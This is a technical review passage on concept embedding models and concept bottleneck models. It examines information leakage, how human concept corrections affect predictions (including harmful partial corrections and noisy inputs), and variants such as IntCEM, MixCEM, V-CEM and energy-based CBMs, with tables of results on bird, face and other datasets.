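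This behavior could be intended. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted the model to depend only on c⁺ when the concept is present and only on c⁻ when it is absent, so an unused embedding does not need to be informative. But because the score measures information about species, a c⁻ that identifies the species well for crows and badly for gulls can play its intended role without necessarily describing the absence of white wings.

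Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs still face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and "favour accuracy over interpretability". They consider CEMs potentially unsuitable for high-risk uses such as medicine. If even a complex predictor can't predict the label from the true concepts, and no more labelled concepts are available, they advise against using a concept-based model for the task.

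### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that CEMs leak but argues that the aim should be to control leakage rather than eliminate it. Concept sets are usually incomplete, he says, so an accurate model must get information from the input that the concepts don't contain, which is leakage by definition. He adds that user studies suggest people won't give up much accuracy for a more interpretable model.

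He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation Ĉᵢ splits into a part that an intervention changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ, that together meet two conditions. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i for all concepts except the i-th.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localization means that the part of the bottleneck changed by an intervention, C̄ᵢ, adds as much information about the label to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the rest of the bottleneck already encodes that the wings are white, C̄ᵢ adds nothing, and localization can fail.

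The Hybrid CBM splits clearly into the concept's score, C̄ᵢ, and the unlabelled units. A CEM has no obvious split, because an intervention replaces one whole vector with another. Interconcept leakage also directly threatens localization, since it places information about one concept in the vectors of the others. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training with interventions to encourage localization indirectly, but acknowledges that optimising for it directly is probably intractable with high-dimensional representations. A CEM's accuracy and responsiveness to corrections don't establish that its leakage is benign.

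His main example is a Hybrid CBM that classifies bird species using 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled units. He trained it with an extra loss on the species it predicts after all the concepts have been corrected, and compared it with an independently trained CBM, which can't leak in this way.

| Measure | Hybrid CBM | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% ± 0.26 | 47.61% ± 1.01 |
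| Mean concept AUC | 93.65% ± 0.22 | 93.90% ± 0.11 |

The Hybrid CBM is far more accurate than the other model and predicts its concepts about as well. Missing concepts can't fully account for the other model's 47.61% accuracy, since Parisini and colleagues' small network reached 83.6% when given the true values of 22 bird concepts. Many of the errors must come from wrong concept predictions, which do more damage when there are few other concepts to compensate. Leakage here also makes up for an imperfect encoder. The formal condition for completeness doesn't capture this because it uses the true concepts.

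Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two label predictors use the concepts. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a Hybrid CBM trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He asks why the leaky model should count as less interpretable if it relies on nearly the same concepts.

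Large weights are weak evidence of reliance, though. A unit's contribution is its weight times its activation, and the unlabelled units' activations, unlike the concept scores, can fall outside the range 0 to 1. A unit with a small weight can therefore contribute a lot, and 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The unlabelled units presumably provide much of the 26-point gain, although they rarely appear among the top five.

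He made this comparison on a Hybrid CBM. It would be harder on a CEM, which has 16 weights per concept and species, and the effect of those weights depends on vectors that change with the photograph. Therefore, the finding that a well-trained Hybrid CBM weights concepts as a non-leaky model would doesn't carry over to CEMs.

### What a user can reconstruct

Part of the dispute is whether an explanation should account for the model's prediction or for the correct answer. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are incomplete, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions, so the user loses little from leakage. This argument conflates the two. If a CBM passes on only rounded concept values, those values and the weights completely determine its prediction, so they explain why the model chose a species even if they aren't enough to identify the right one.

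Barbiero and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, call a variable conditionally interpretable given a set of concepts if nothing else in the input provides further information about it. The rounded CBM's predicted label meets this condition even when the model's concepts are incomplete, but a CEM's generally does not, because the photograph affects the prediction through the vectors as well as the probabilities.

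A user who sees only a CEM's concept probabilities can check which concepts the model predicts are present and spot mistakes. On the bird dataset, she could often guess the predicted species too, since a Fuzzy CBM reached 72.98% accuracy using only 112 probabilities, though those probabilities may also have leaked information. She can't work out how much each concept contributed, or whether it counted for or against the species, because that depends on vectors she doesn't see.

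On the faces, a user who knew six concepts for certain could narrow the 256 classes to four. The CEM can distinguish among those four using information about two attributes that have no names in the model, and the list of probabilities doesn't show that information. The CEM may also predict a class outside the four. The label predictor receives the vectors, so a CEM can give an attribute a low probability and still predict a class that requires it. The user can detect this contradiction because she knows how the classes are defined. With birds, she would need a table of each species' attributes.

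One could measure how much the probabilities leave out by training a separate predictor on them and counting how often its label matches the CEM's. Concept accuracy cannot replace this test, because stronger concept supervision in Parisini and colleagues' experiments made the probabilities more accurate and less leaky but also increased the information about other concepts in the vectors that determined the label.

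## Correcting a concept by switching embeddings

A CEM's concept probabilities don't show how the model uses them, but a user can test this by changing one. When a birder sets "has white wings" to absent, only that concept's mixture changes. The photograph, the latent code and all 224 vectors stay the same, so any change in the species totals must come from the switch. An intervention is therefore a causal test of whether the model treats the negative embedding as "absent".

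If the birder replaces the predicted probability p with her own value t, a species' total changes by

(t − p) × w·(c⁺ − c⁻)

where w stands for the label predictor's weights for that concept and species. In the earlier worked example, w·(c⁺ − c⁻) is 2.7. Setting t to 0 lowers the total by only 0.27 if p was 0.1, but by 2.43 if p was 0.9. Confirming a confident prediction reveals little, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes. A correction to "absent" fixes a false alarm and a correction to "present" fixes an omission. Both depend on the same difference between the vectors, but they happen on different photographs, so a model could handle one well and the other badly.

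### Right corrections on birds and faces

In their 2022 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected increasing numbers of randomly chosen concepts and measured accuracy on the test images. They corrected the six face concepts one at a time. For the birds, they followed Koh and colleagues in correcting whole groups of mutually exclusive concepts, such as all the wing colours. The 112 bird concepts form 28 such groups.

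The CEM responded strongly to corrections on both datasets. The Hybrid CBM hardly responded, and after several corrections even the scalar CBMs were more accurate. All the models had similar concept accuracy, so worse concept prediction doesn't explain the Hybrid CBM's weak response. Passing on logits instead of probabilities didn't help it. The models ranked in the same order in a repeat of the experiment with a smaller image network.

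Much of the CEM's response to corrections came from RandInt, the random corrections made during training. A CEM trained without RandInt gained significantly less from corrections. RandInt made the CEM more accurate than the scalar CBMs once a person had set a large share of the concepts, most clearly on the faces. It improved ordinary CBMs a little on the birds but made them worse on the faces. A Hybrid CBM trained with RandInt still fell well short of the CEM.

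According to the paper's abstract, corrections help CEMs more than standard CBMs, but results in an appendix show that this depends on the concept set. On the bird dataset, where the concepts are complete, jointly and independently trained Fuzzy CBMs tended to respond better to accurate corrections than the CEM did. Only the sequentially trained Fuzzy CBM did worse than the CEM. On the face dataset, corrections improved sequential and independent CBMs only slightly, and the CEM outperformed them by a large margin.

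Both results make sense because a CEM's vectors still carry information about the individual image after a correction. All birds of a species share the same concept labels, so once a person has corrected all 28 groups, a scalar CBM gets exactly the same input for every crow. A CEM still gets a different set of vectors for each crow, so a photograph that the image network has misread can still mislead the label predictor. On the faces, the same kind of information can help the CEM choose among the four classes that the six true values leave open, while a scalar CBM that receives only those values can't choose among them.

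These curves don't separate corrections to "absent" from corrections to "present". For the bird images, correcting the wing-colour group can set white to absent and grey to present in a single step. For a fully corrected bird, the label predictor receives mostly negative embeddings, but most of those concepts already had predictions close to 0, so correcting them changes little. The face images would be better for comparing the accuracy gained from correcting false positives with the accuracy gained from correcting false negatives, because their concepts are about evenly split between present and absent and the researchers corrected them individually.

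### Wrong corrections and hypothetical ones

People make mistakes when they correct concepts, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also set concepts to the wrong value on purpose. The Boolean and Fuzzy CBMs lost accuracy quickly. The CEM lost little accuracy after a few errors, but more as the errors added up. The Hybrid CBM's accuracy barely changed with either wrong or right corrections.

The researchers suggest that a CEM's "incorrect" embedding still carries information about the task that the label predictor can use, but they left this for future work. As an invented example, suppose a photograph shows a white-winged gull and c⁺ contributes 1.5 to the total for the right species. If c⁻ also carries signs of a gull, it might contribute 0.9, so a birder who wrongly sets white wings to absent would lower the total by only 0.6. In a scalar CBM with a weight of 2.7, the same mistake would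 lower the total by up to 2.7 for any bird.

Another possible explanation is that the other 111 mixtures also contain information about the species, so a single wrong correction might do little damage even if the selected vector were useless. To distinguish between the explanations, one could replace the gull's own c⁻ with an average c⁻ from many birds. If accuracy under wrong corrections fell sharply, the gull's own vector must have been helping.

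If the researchers' explanation is right, the same robustness makes interventions less useful for answering hypothetical questions. A birder might set white wings to absent by mistake, or because she wants to know whether the model would still predict a gull if the wings were not white. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present such hypothetical questions as one use of interventions. The model receives the same photograph and the same t = 0 in both cases, so it performs the same calculation. If the prediction changes little when she makes the mistake, it also changes little when she asks the question. The vector selected for "absent" was computed from a photograph of white wings, and switching to it doesn't remove what the photograph showed.

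The embedding that doesn't match the true concept value, c⁻ for the gull, is the least trained for such a switch because it gets little or no direct gradient from the species label. This fits the alignment leakage that Parisini and colleagues found on the birds. Their result doesn't contradict the 2022 explanation, because a mismatched vector with less information about the species can still reduce the effect of a mistake.

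The wrong corrections on the birds also test the positive embeddings more than the negative ones. About nine in ten bird labels are 0, so setting randomly chosen concepts to the wrong value would mostly switch them to "present". On the faces, roughly half of the wrong corrections select a negative embedding, so those results are more relevant to how the model treats absence.

### Simulating a sequence of corrections

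RandInt doesn't specifically train a CEM to improve as it receives more corrections. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the intervention-aware CEM (IntCEM) to change this. It keeps the CEM's embeddings and mixing formula and adds a small network called the intervention policy. The policy takes the current bottleneck and a list of the concepts corrected so far, and gives each concept a probability of being the best one to ask about next.

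A training step works as follows:

1. Each concept is set to its true value with probability 0.25, as in RandInt.
2. The model draws a number of further corrections, T, between 1 and a maximum that varies from 2 to 6 over training.
3. The policy picks the T concepts one after another, and the true value replaces the prediction each time.
4. The model predicts the label from the bottleneck as it was before these T corrections and again after them.

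The loss has three parts. One is the usual concept loss. The second is a weighted average of the two label losses,

(loss before + γᵀ × loss after) / (1 + γᵀ)

with γ set to 1.1. The prediction after the corrections therefore counts for 52% of this average when T is 1 and for 64% when T is 6, which is a fairly gentle push. The third part trains the policy to imitate an oracle called Skyline. At each step, Skyline looks at the true label and chooses the concept whose correction would raise that label's probability the most. It can't be used on new photographs, because there the label is unknown, but the policy can learn from its choices during training.

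The researchers tested IntCEM on the bird task, a version of it with only 22 concepts in 7 groups, and the face task. They also used a digit task, in which the model must predict whether twelve handwritten digits add up to at least half the maximum possible sum. Before any corrections, the models scored as follows. The task scores are accuracies for birds and faces and AUCs for digits, all in percent.

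| Task | Task score, CEM / IntCEM | Concept AUC, CEM / IntCEM |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 79.00 / 78.03 | 94.46 / 92.51 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 75.52 / 74.70 | 94.65 / 94.42 |
| Faces | 31.04 / 38.09 | 85.28 / 88.25 |
| Digits, all 12 labelled | 90.13 / 92.07 | 85.51 / 85.26 |
| Digits, 8 of 12 labelled | 86.61 / 89.43 | 86.98 / 87.13 |

IntCEM lost about a percentage point of accuracy on the birds and gained seven on the faces. When the concepts to correct were chosen at random, it was significantly more accurate than every other model on all five tasks, including the full bird task, where scalar CBMs had responded better to corrections than the original CEM. Correcting about a quarter of the concepts raised IntCEM's accuracy by roughly ten points on the birds and faces.

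After many corrections, an IntCEM corrected on randomly chosen concepts outperformed even an ordinary CEM corrected on concepts chosen by Skyline. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the Skyline result the theoretical best for a CEM, which is slightly too strong because Skyline picks the best single concept at each step, and a different combination could do better. The comparison still shows that the gain comes partly from how IntCEM uses corrections, not only from choosing better concepts to correct.

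An IntCEM trained on random sequences of corrections responded less well to corrections than one trained with the learned policy. At test time, the policy's choices were as good as or better than those of CooP, an existing method that selects concepts that are both uncertain and likely to change the prediction. The policy was also up to twice as fast.

None of this required purer embeddings. The researchers detected more leakage in IntCEM's representations than in those of CBMs or ordinary CEMs, and they suggest that leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer representations. A switch selects another vector without erasing its contents, so the model can learn to use leaked information after a correction. Because the simulated corrections are always right, the species loss after them trains the embedding that matches the true value, and a gull's c⁻ remains as poorly trained for hypothetical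 questions as before. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also warn that IntCEM becomes more receptive to every kind of intervention, including malicious ones.

### A loss on the fully corrected bottleneck

A simpler approach, without the policy or the sequences, uses the extra loss that Espinosa Zarlenga applied to his Hybrid CBM. This loss penalises wrong labels after all the concepts have been corrected at once, and needs only one more pass through the label predictor. It increased a CEM's total training time by about 10%, with code that had not been optimised much.

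He tested it on the birds with 22 concepts. A CEM trained with RandInt responded to corrections about as well as, or better than, an independently trained CBM. A CEM without RandInt hardly responded at all, and neither did jointly trained CBMs that pass on logits or Hybrid CBMs with many free units. When he gave the new loss a large weight, all three kinds of model became responsive. The Hybrid CBMs did so without losing label or concept accuracy.

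A Hybrid CBM has a single score per concept, but with the right loss it responds to corrections too. So the CEM's advantage over the Hybrid CBM in 2022, which seemed to come from having two vectors to switch between, doesn't show that absence needs a vector of its own. A good response to corrections shows that training has taught the label predictor to use the concept's value.

RandInt resembles the new loss only loosely, although Espinosa Zarlenga describes it as an approximation of that loss. With 22 concepts and a probability of 0.25 for each, RandInt corrects five or six concepts on an average photograph and would correct all 22 about once in 18 trillion attempts. The new loss trains the model on fully corrected bottlenecks rather than the partly corrected ones that RandInt produces. A birder will usually check only a few concepts, which leaves the model in a state that the new loss never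 covers.

### When a right correction makes things worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study those in-between states. They define the harm of a set of corrections as the average label loss after making them minus the average loss before. Endpoint harm is the harm after correcting every concept, and partial harm is the harm after correcting only some. Verghese and colleagues prove that sufficiency and localization, which co-author Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed as the conditions for benign leakage, don't prevent harm.

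The proof constructs an example. A known concept C and a hidden factor U are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is Y = C + bU. The model predicts C correctly most of the time. It also has one extra unit Z, which is 1 if the *predicted* concept differs from U and 0 otherwise. The label predictor compares Z with the concept score to recover U. This recovers U exactly as long as the score is the one the model used to compute Z.

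Now suppose that the model gets C wrong. Its estimate of U is still right, so its prediction is off by only 1. Then a person corrects C while Z stays the same. The predictor compares Z with a score that no longer belongs to it and gets U wrong, which shifts the prediction by b. With b = 3, the four possible errors are:

| C | U | Label | Predicted C | Z | Prediction before correction | Prediction after correction |
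|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows are corrections to "absent" and the last two are corrections to "present". Every correction is right, and each increases the error from 1 to 3.

Localization holds exactly in this example, but sufficiency holds only approximately, because Z and the true concept together don't quite determine U. This sufficiency gap shrinks as the model gets C wrong less often, while the harm from correcting C grows with b. If the model gets C wrong once in a thousand cases and b is 100, the gap is about 0.011 bits, but correcting C raises the average squared error from 0.001 to 10. With a low enough error rate and a large enough b, the gap can be made as small and the harm as large as one likes.

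The harm is unlimited partly because the labels are numbers that can be arbitrarily far apart. The correction doesn't change the share of wrong predictions, since the model is wrong in the same cases before and after it. The theorem leaves open whether harm is possible when sufficiency holds exactly. It states more precisely Espinosa Zarlenga's own caution that a well-organised representation can't guarantee correct use.

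The construction uses a Hybrid CBM, but a CEM can do the same thing with one number per embedding. Let c⁻ be 3Z and c⁺ be 1 + 3(1 − Z). If the concept probability is close to 0 or 1, the mixture reproduces every prediction in the table. In the first row, the true label is 0, but the model wrongly selects c⁺, whose value is 1. When the birder corrects the concept to "absent", the correction selects c⁻, whose value is 3. The negative embedding contains a fact about U in a form that is correct only when the model itself predicts absence. RandInt and the fully corrected loss both discourage this, because they train the model on cases where the true value replaces a wrong prediction.

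### Making each correction count

To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss. During training, they correct a random set of concepts, then one more. The penalty equals any increase in label loss from the additional correction, and is zero if the loss doesn't increase. They block this penalty from changing the concept predictions, so the extra units and the label predictor have to adapt instead.

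The first tests of the loss used synthetic data with five known concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones, and tried every possible order of corrections. When training included no loss on corrected concepts, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The fully corrected loss removed the endpoint harm but left some partial harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Giving the hidden concepts more influence on the label increased endpoint harm and made harmful orders more common, but it didn't increase the largest partial harm.

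On the birds, they trained Hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and tried 512 random orders of correction for each. The fully corrected loss changed the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting everything now helped slightly. The other results were:

| Training | Largest partial harm | Orders with some harm | Species accuracy | Concept error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
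| No loss on corrected concepts | – | – | 77.94% | 0.1410 |
| Fully corrected loss | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% | 0.1558 |
| Fully corrected and monotonic loss | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% | 0.1461 |

The researchers count an order as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point, so the size of the harm is more informative than the 91.2%. An increase of 0.0054 in the average loss means that the probability given to the right species typically falls by about half a percent of its value, which is negligible for most purposes. But these are averages over the test photographs, and a correction could still do much more harm to the prediction for a particular bird.

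The experiments include no CEMs, so we can't assume the numbers hold for them. RandInt trains a CEM on partly corrected bottlenecks, which might make it less prone to harm from partial correction than a model trained only on fully corrected ones. Applying the monotonic loss to a CEM would also take some care. In a Hybrid CBM, the concept scores can stay fixed while the extra units change, but the 2022 CEM computes p from each concept's two embeddings, so a penalty that changes the embeddings also changes the concept predictions.

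Verghese and colleagues corrected concepts one at a time, and they point out that changing one concept without the related ones can produce a combination that was absent from the label predictor's training data. For example, a bird could briefly be marked as having both white and grey wings. The CEM experiments avoided most such combinations by correcting whole groups of related concepts together.

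Concept realignment, which Singhi and colleagues proposed in 2024, is another way to address the problem. It uses a correction to one concept to update the predictions for others. If a birder says that the wings are not white, the probability of grey wings can rise without a second correction. In a CEM, this would give more weight to the positive embedding for grey wings. But if realignment changes only the probabilities, the negative embedding for white wings stays the same and keeps whatever information it took from the photograph.

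## Corrections on inputs unlike the training data

A photograph can differ from the training data because of a noisy camera, a blurred lens or an unusual background. The model is likely to be wrong about such a photograph, so the birder's correction should be especially valuable if she can still see that the wings aren't white. But in a CEM the correction only chooses between two vectors that the model computes from that same photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 and named it leakage poisoning.

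### How distortion survives a correction

In the earlier worked example, the negative embedding for white wings was (−0.2, 1), and it contributed −1.2 to one species' total. Suppose noise changes the latent code so that the same layer outputs (1.5, −0.5) instead. When the birder sets white wings to absent, the model correctly passes on the negative embedding, but that embedding now contributes 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. This is more than the 1.5 that the presence of white wings contributed in the original example. In a scalar CBM, her correction sets the concept's value to 0 whether the photograph is clean or noisy.

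Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted a CEM's bottlenecks for clean and noisy bird photographs. The two kinds formed separate groups, even after every concept had been corrected. Most of the vectors in a fully corrected bottleneck are negative embeddings, but the researchers didn't separately measure how much the noise damaged them.

Their main test used salt-and-pepper noise, which changed up to 5% of an image's colour values to the maximum and up to 5% to zero. They then corrected randomly chosen groups of related concepts. The table shows species accuracy in percent, on clean photographs and then on noisy ones, for models trained with 22 bird concepts.

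| Model | No corrections | 40% of groups | 80% of groups | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM | 56.5 / 5.4 | 65.4 / 23.4 | 76.4 / 64.4 | 79.6 / 79.6 |
| Hybrid CBM | 72.1 / 4.8 | 78.5 / 9.0 | 85.4 / 18.9 | 87.5 / 24.3 |
| CEM | 74.4 / 6.8 | 82.9 / 17.5 | 90.0 / 36.8 | 92.1 / 44.6 |
| IntCEM | 72.6 / 8.0 | 85.0 / 29.8 | 94.0 / 66.5 | 96.1 / 78.0 |
| Corrected concepts only | 0.5 | 18.7 | 73.9 | 87.6 |

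The last row is an estimate of the best accuracy possible from the corrected concepts alone, without the photograph. The researchers propose this as a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability. On noisy photographs, the CEM with all groups corrected falls 43 points short of it, so a birder who had checked all 22 concepts would identify the species much more accurately by looking it up in a table than by using the model.

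The Hybrid CBM does even worse here, but it outperforms the CEM on the animal photographs when all 85 concepts have labels. With every concept corrected on noisy images, the Hybrid CBM reaches 99.3% and the CEM 44.8%. The Hybrid CBM's label predictor then has 85 clean scores beside 50 distorted units, and it can apparently rely on the scores. The CEM's label predictor has no clean inputs, because every vector comes from the noisy photograph. The CEM was supposed to improve on the Hybrid CBM by attaching the extra capacity to named concepts, but this also puts the distortion into the part of the model that a person corrects.

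Espinosa Zarlenga, who otherwise defends leakage, accepts that it may severely weaken corrections when inputs differ from the training data. The three designs below are meant to prevent this by making some or all of each concept's pair of vectors independent of the input.

### MixCEM: a fixed vector plus an adjustment

The mixture of concept embeddings model (MixCEM), from the same 2025 paper, gives each concept two global embeddings, ḡ⁺ and ḡ⁻, which are the same for every photograph. It also computes two residuals, r⁺ and r⁻, from the photograph's latent code, each with one linear layer. The concept probability depends on the sums:

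p = σ(u·(ḡ⁺ + r⁺) + v·(ḡ⁻ + r⁻))

The embeddings that go into the mixture contain only part of the residuals:

c⁺ = ḡ⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺

c⁻ = ḡ⁻ + (1 − H(p))·r⁻

Here H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. It is 1 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.5 therefore removes the residuals, a prediction of 0.1 keeps 53% of them, and a prediction of 0.01 keeps 92%. Mixing and corrections then work as in a CEM.

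This gate relies on the finding that a CEM's concept predictions are less certain on noisy photographs, so it doesn't help against confident mistakes. If noise lowers p to 0.01 for a bird with white wings, the birder's correction selects ḡ⁺ plus 92% of a distorted residual. (As the formulas are written, her correction changes p in the mixture but not in the gate.) After training, the researchers recalibrate each concept with Platt scaling to make overconfidence less common. They replace the logit z with az + b and fit a and b to held-out photographs.

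MixCEM also drops residuals at random during training, so that the label predictor learns to work without them. At test time, it makes 50 predictions, each with residuals dropped at random, and averages them.

The training loss has three parts:

task loss + λc × concept loss + λp × task loss using only the global embeddings

For the third part, the model selects ḡ⁺ or ḡ⁻ according to the true concept labels and leaves out the residuals. Since fixed vectors are equivalent to scalar scores, this amounts to training an ordinary CBM's label predictor on true concept values inside the larger model. It directly trains ḡ⁻ to be useful without information from the photograph. MixCEM also keeps RandInt.

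The third part of the loss, weighted by λp, seems to matter most for corrections. In tests on the 22-concept bird dataset with a quarter of the training data, small values of λp made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy photographs. Randomly dropping residuals made little difference in these tests, though it clearly helped on the face dataset. The model responded well to corrections even without the concept loss. None of these tests removed the entropy gate, so its separate contribution is unknown.

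Before any corrections, MixCEM is about as accurate as a CEM on clean data. MixCEM scores 74.5% and the CEM 74.4% on the 22-concept bird task, and they score 89.9% and 91.1% on the animal task. MixCEM's concept predictions are slightly worse, with a mean AUC of 87.2% on the 22-concept bird task, compared with 89.4% for the CEM. On the full bird task, a pass through the training data took MixCEM 50 seconds instead of 30, but prediction took only 4% longer.

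The next table gives accuracy after every concept is corrected, again on clean and then noisy images. It includes the probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2023. ProbCBM draws each embedding from a distribution that depends on the image, but a correction replaces the embedding with a learned mean that is the same for all images. A fully corrected ProbCBM therefore shows what accuracy is possible with fixed vectors.

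| Task | CEM | MixCEM | ProbCBM | Concepts only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 98.8 / 96.1 | 99.8 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 | 100 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 92.1 / 44.6 | 96.6 / 90.4 | 87.8 / 87.8 | 87.6 |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 98.9 / 44.8 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 96.7 / 35.5 | 98.5 / 83.7 | 75.6 / 75.6 | 76.4 |
| Faces, 6 concepts | 54.8 / 11.8 | 69.2 / 62.5 | 63.0 / 63.0 | 54.8 |

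When the concepts determine the label, as in the first and third rows, a fully corrected model needs only fixed vectors. On the noisy animals, where the concepts don't fully determine the label, MixCEM beats the fixed vectors by eight points, so its residuals must still carry some useful information despite the noise.

On noisy faces, the residuals show no measurable benefit. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that they help here too, because MixCEM's 62.5% is above the 54.8% estimated for the concepts alone. But that estimate, which comes from a small network trained on partly masked concept labels, must be about eight points too low, because a fully corrected ProbCBM reaches 63.0% using only the six concept values.

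Correcting every concept is also unusual because, as Verghese and colleagues note, a model may have hundreds of them. With 40% of the concept groups corrected on the noisy bird dataset with 22 concepts, MixCEM's accuracy is 40.7%, far better than the CEM's 17.5%, but it still misclassifies most birds.

The researchers tried several other shifts:

- **Image quality.** They shrank images, blurred them, or rotated and rescaled them. On images reduced to a quarter of their size, a fully corrected MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than a CEM or an IntCEM.
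- **House numbers.** Models learned from handwriting whether eleven digits add up to more than a quarter of the maximum, with labels for only five of the digits. The test images used digits from photographed house numbers. After full correction, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points above the CEM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 3 above ProbCBM's.
- **Backgrounds.** In TravelingBirds, a dataset by Koh and colleagues, each species has a typical background during training and a different one in the test. With 22 concepts, a fully corrected MixCEM beat IntCEM by more than ten points.

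With all 112 concepts, however, ProbCBM, the scalar CBM and the Hybrid CBM were all more accurate than MixCEM on the new backgrounds before any corrections. The researchers suggest that constant representations make a model less likely to learn to use the background. This could explain the results for ProbCBM and the scalar CBM, but not for the Hybrid CBM, whose unlabelled units can encode the background freely.

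MixCEM also can't help when the distortion hides the concept from both the model and the birder. If she can't see the wings, she can't correct the model's prediction about them, and any residual that passes the gate remains in the mixture.

### V-CEM: replacing the whole embedding

In *V-CEM*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) make a corrected concept's embedding independent of the photograph. Their variational concept embedding model treats each embedding as a random draw. For each concept, the model learns two centres, μ⁺ for presence and μ⁻ for absence, and places a normal distribution with variance 1 around each. These two distributions are the same for all inputs. Without a correction, the model draws the embedding from a third normal distribution, with mean m and variances s² that a network computes from the input and the concept prediction.

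The training loss for k concepts is

(1/k) × concept loss + 0.1 × task loss + 0.05 × prior matching.

Prior matching penalises the distance between the input's own distribution and the one for the concept's state. For each concept it equals

½ [‖m − μ‖² + Σ(s² − log s² − 1)]

where μ is μ⁺ or μ⁻ and the sum runs over the entries of the embedding. The term is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It comes from a standard lower bound on the log-probability of the concepts and the label given the input, although the weights of 0.1 and 0.05 are practical choices.

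For birds without white wings, this term would pull all the negative embeddings towards the single point μ⁻. The term's weight controls how much the embeddings can differ. At zero the model behaves like a CEM, and at high values the embeddings hardly vary, so the model approaches an ordinary CBM. On its own, prior matching would also move μ⁻ to the average of m over all training examples that lack the concept, since the average minimises the total squared distance. But random corrections during training also pass μ⁻ to the label predictor, so the task loss affects its position too.

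A correction to "absent" discards the input's embedding and puts μ⁻ in its place, which removes the photograph's influence on that concept.

On familiar data, V-CEM kept the accuracy of a CEM. De Santis and colleagues tested both on two digit tasks, face attributes, restaurant reviews and film reviews:

| Task | CBM, linear predictor | CEM | V-CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
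| Sum of two digits | 44.2% | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| Faces | 49.8% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 63.7% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| Film reviews | 87.3% | 86.8% | 87.9% |

The silhouette score measures how tightly the embeddings cluster by predicted concept state. It compares an embedding's average distance to others in the same state with its average distance to those in the opposite state, and the best possible score is 1. On the restaurant reviews, the score rose from 0.33 for the CEM to 0.59 for V-CEM, compared with 0.70 for the CBM. On the faces, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.41, so the embeddings still varied a great deal within each state.

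To simulate unfamiliar data, the researchers blended the inputs with increasing amounts of random noise and corrected some of the wrong concept predictions. The corrections barely helped the CEM. They helped V-CEM about as much as the CBMs, and more than they helped ProbCBM on every task except the film reviews. The researchers published these results as curves, without exact numbers, and tested no kind of shift other than random noise.

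Even when the model rightly predicts "no white wings" on a noisy photograph, the label predictor receives an embedding affected by the noise. Correcting only the wrong predictions leaves that embedding in place, and V-CEM can't replace it by itself because it can't detect unfamiliar inputs. A birder using V-CEM would therefore benefit from confirming correct predictions too, since confirming "no white wings" replaces the embedding with μ⁻.

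### Energy-based CBMs: a fixed pair

The third design has no input-dependent vectors. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, learn one positive vector v⁺ and one negative vector v⁻ for each concept and freeze both after training. The model works with energies, which are numbers that measure how badly two things fit together. One network takes the photograph x and one of the concept's vectors and outputs an energy E. The probability that the concept is absent is then

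e^(−E(x, v⁻)) / (e^(−E(x, v⁻)) + e^(−E(x, v⁺))).

The model therefore predicts each concept by comparing the photograph with two hypotheses, one of which is the negative vector v⁻. Noise can make the comparison give the wrong result, but it can't change v⁻.

A second network measures how well all the concept vectors fit a candidate species, and a third measures how well the photograph fits the species without using concepts. To predict, the model searches for the concept values and species with the lowest weighted sum of the three energies. During the search, concept values can lie between 0 and 1, and the model mixes v⁺ and v⁻ as a CEM does. It rounds the values at the end.

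When a birder corrects a concept, the energy-based model fixes that value and searches again for the values of the others, so correcting "yellow breast" can also change "yellow belly". This considerably improves its concept predictions. Even without corrections, it got all 112 bird concepts right on 71.3% of photographs, compared with 39.6% for a CEM. It also named the species correctly slightly more often, on 81.2% of photographs compared with 79.6%.

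However, corrections improved its species predictions less, and its accuracy stayed below the CBM's and the CEM's. Xu and colleagues attribute this to those two models' strict concept bottlenecks, which let a few correct concepts have a large effect. The CBM does have a strict bottleneck, but a CEM's vectors carry plenty of other information. A more likely reason is the direct energy between photograph and species, which no correction changes. At test time, this energy has at least 100 times the weight of the energy between concepts and species, although the raw energies may differ in scale.

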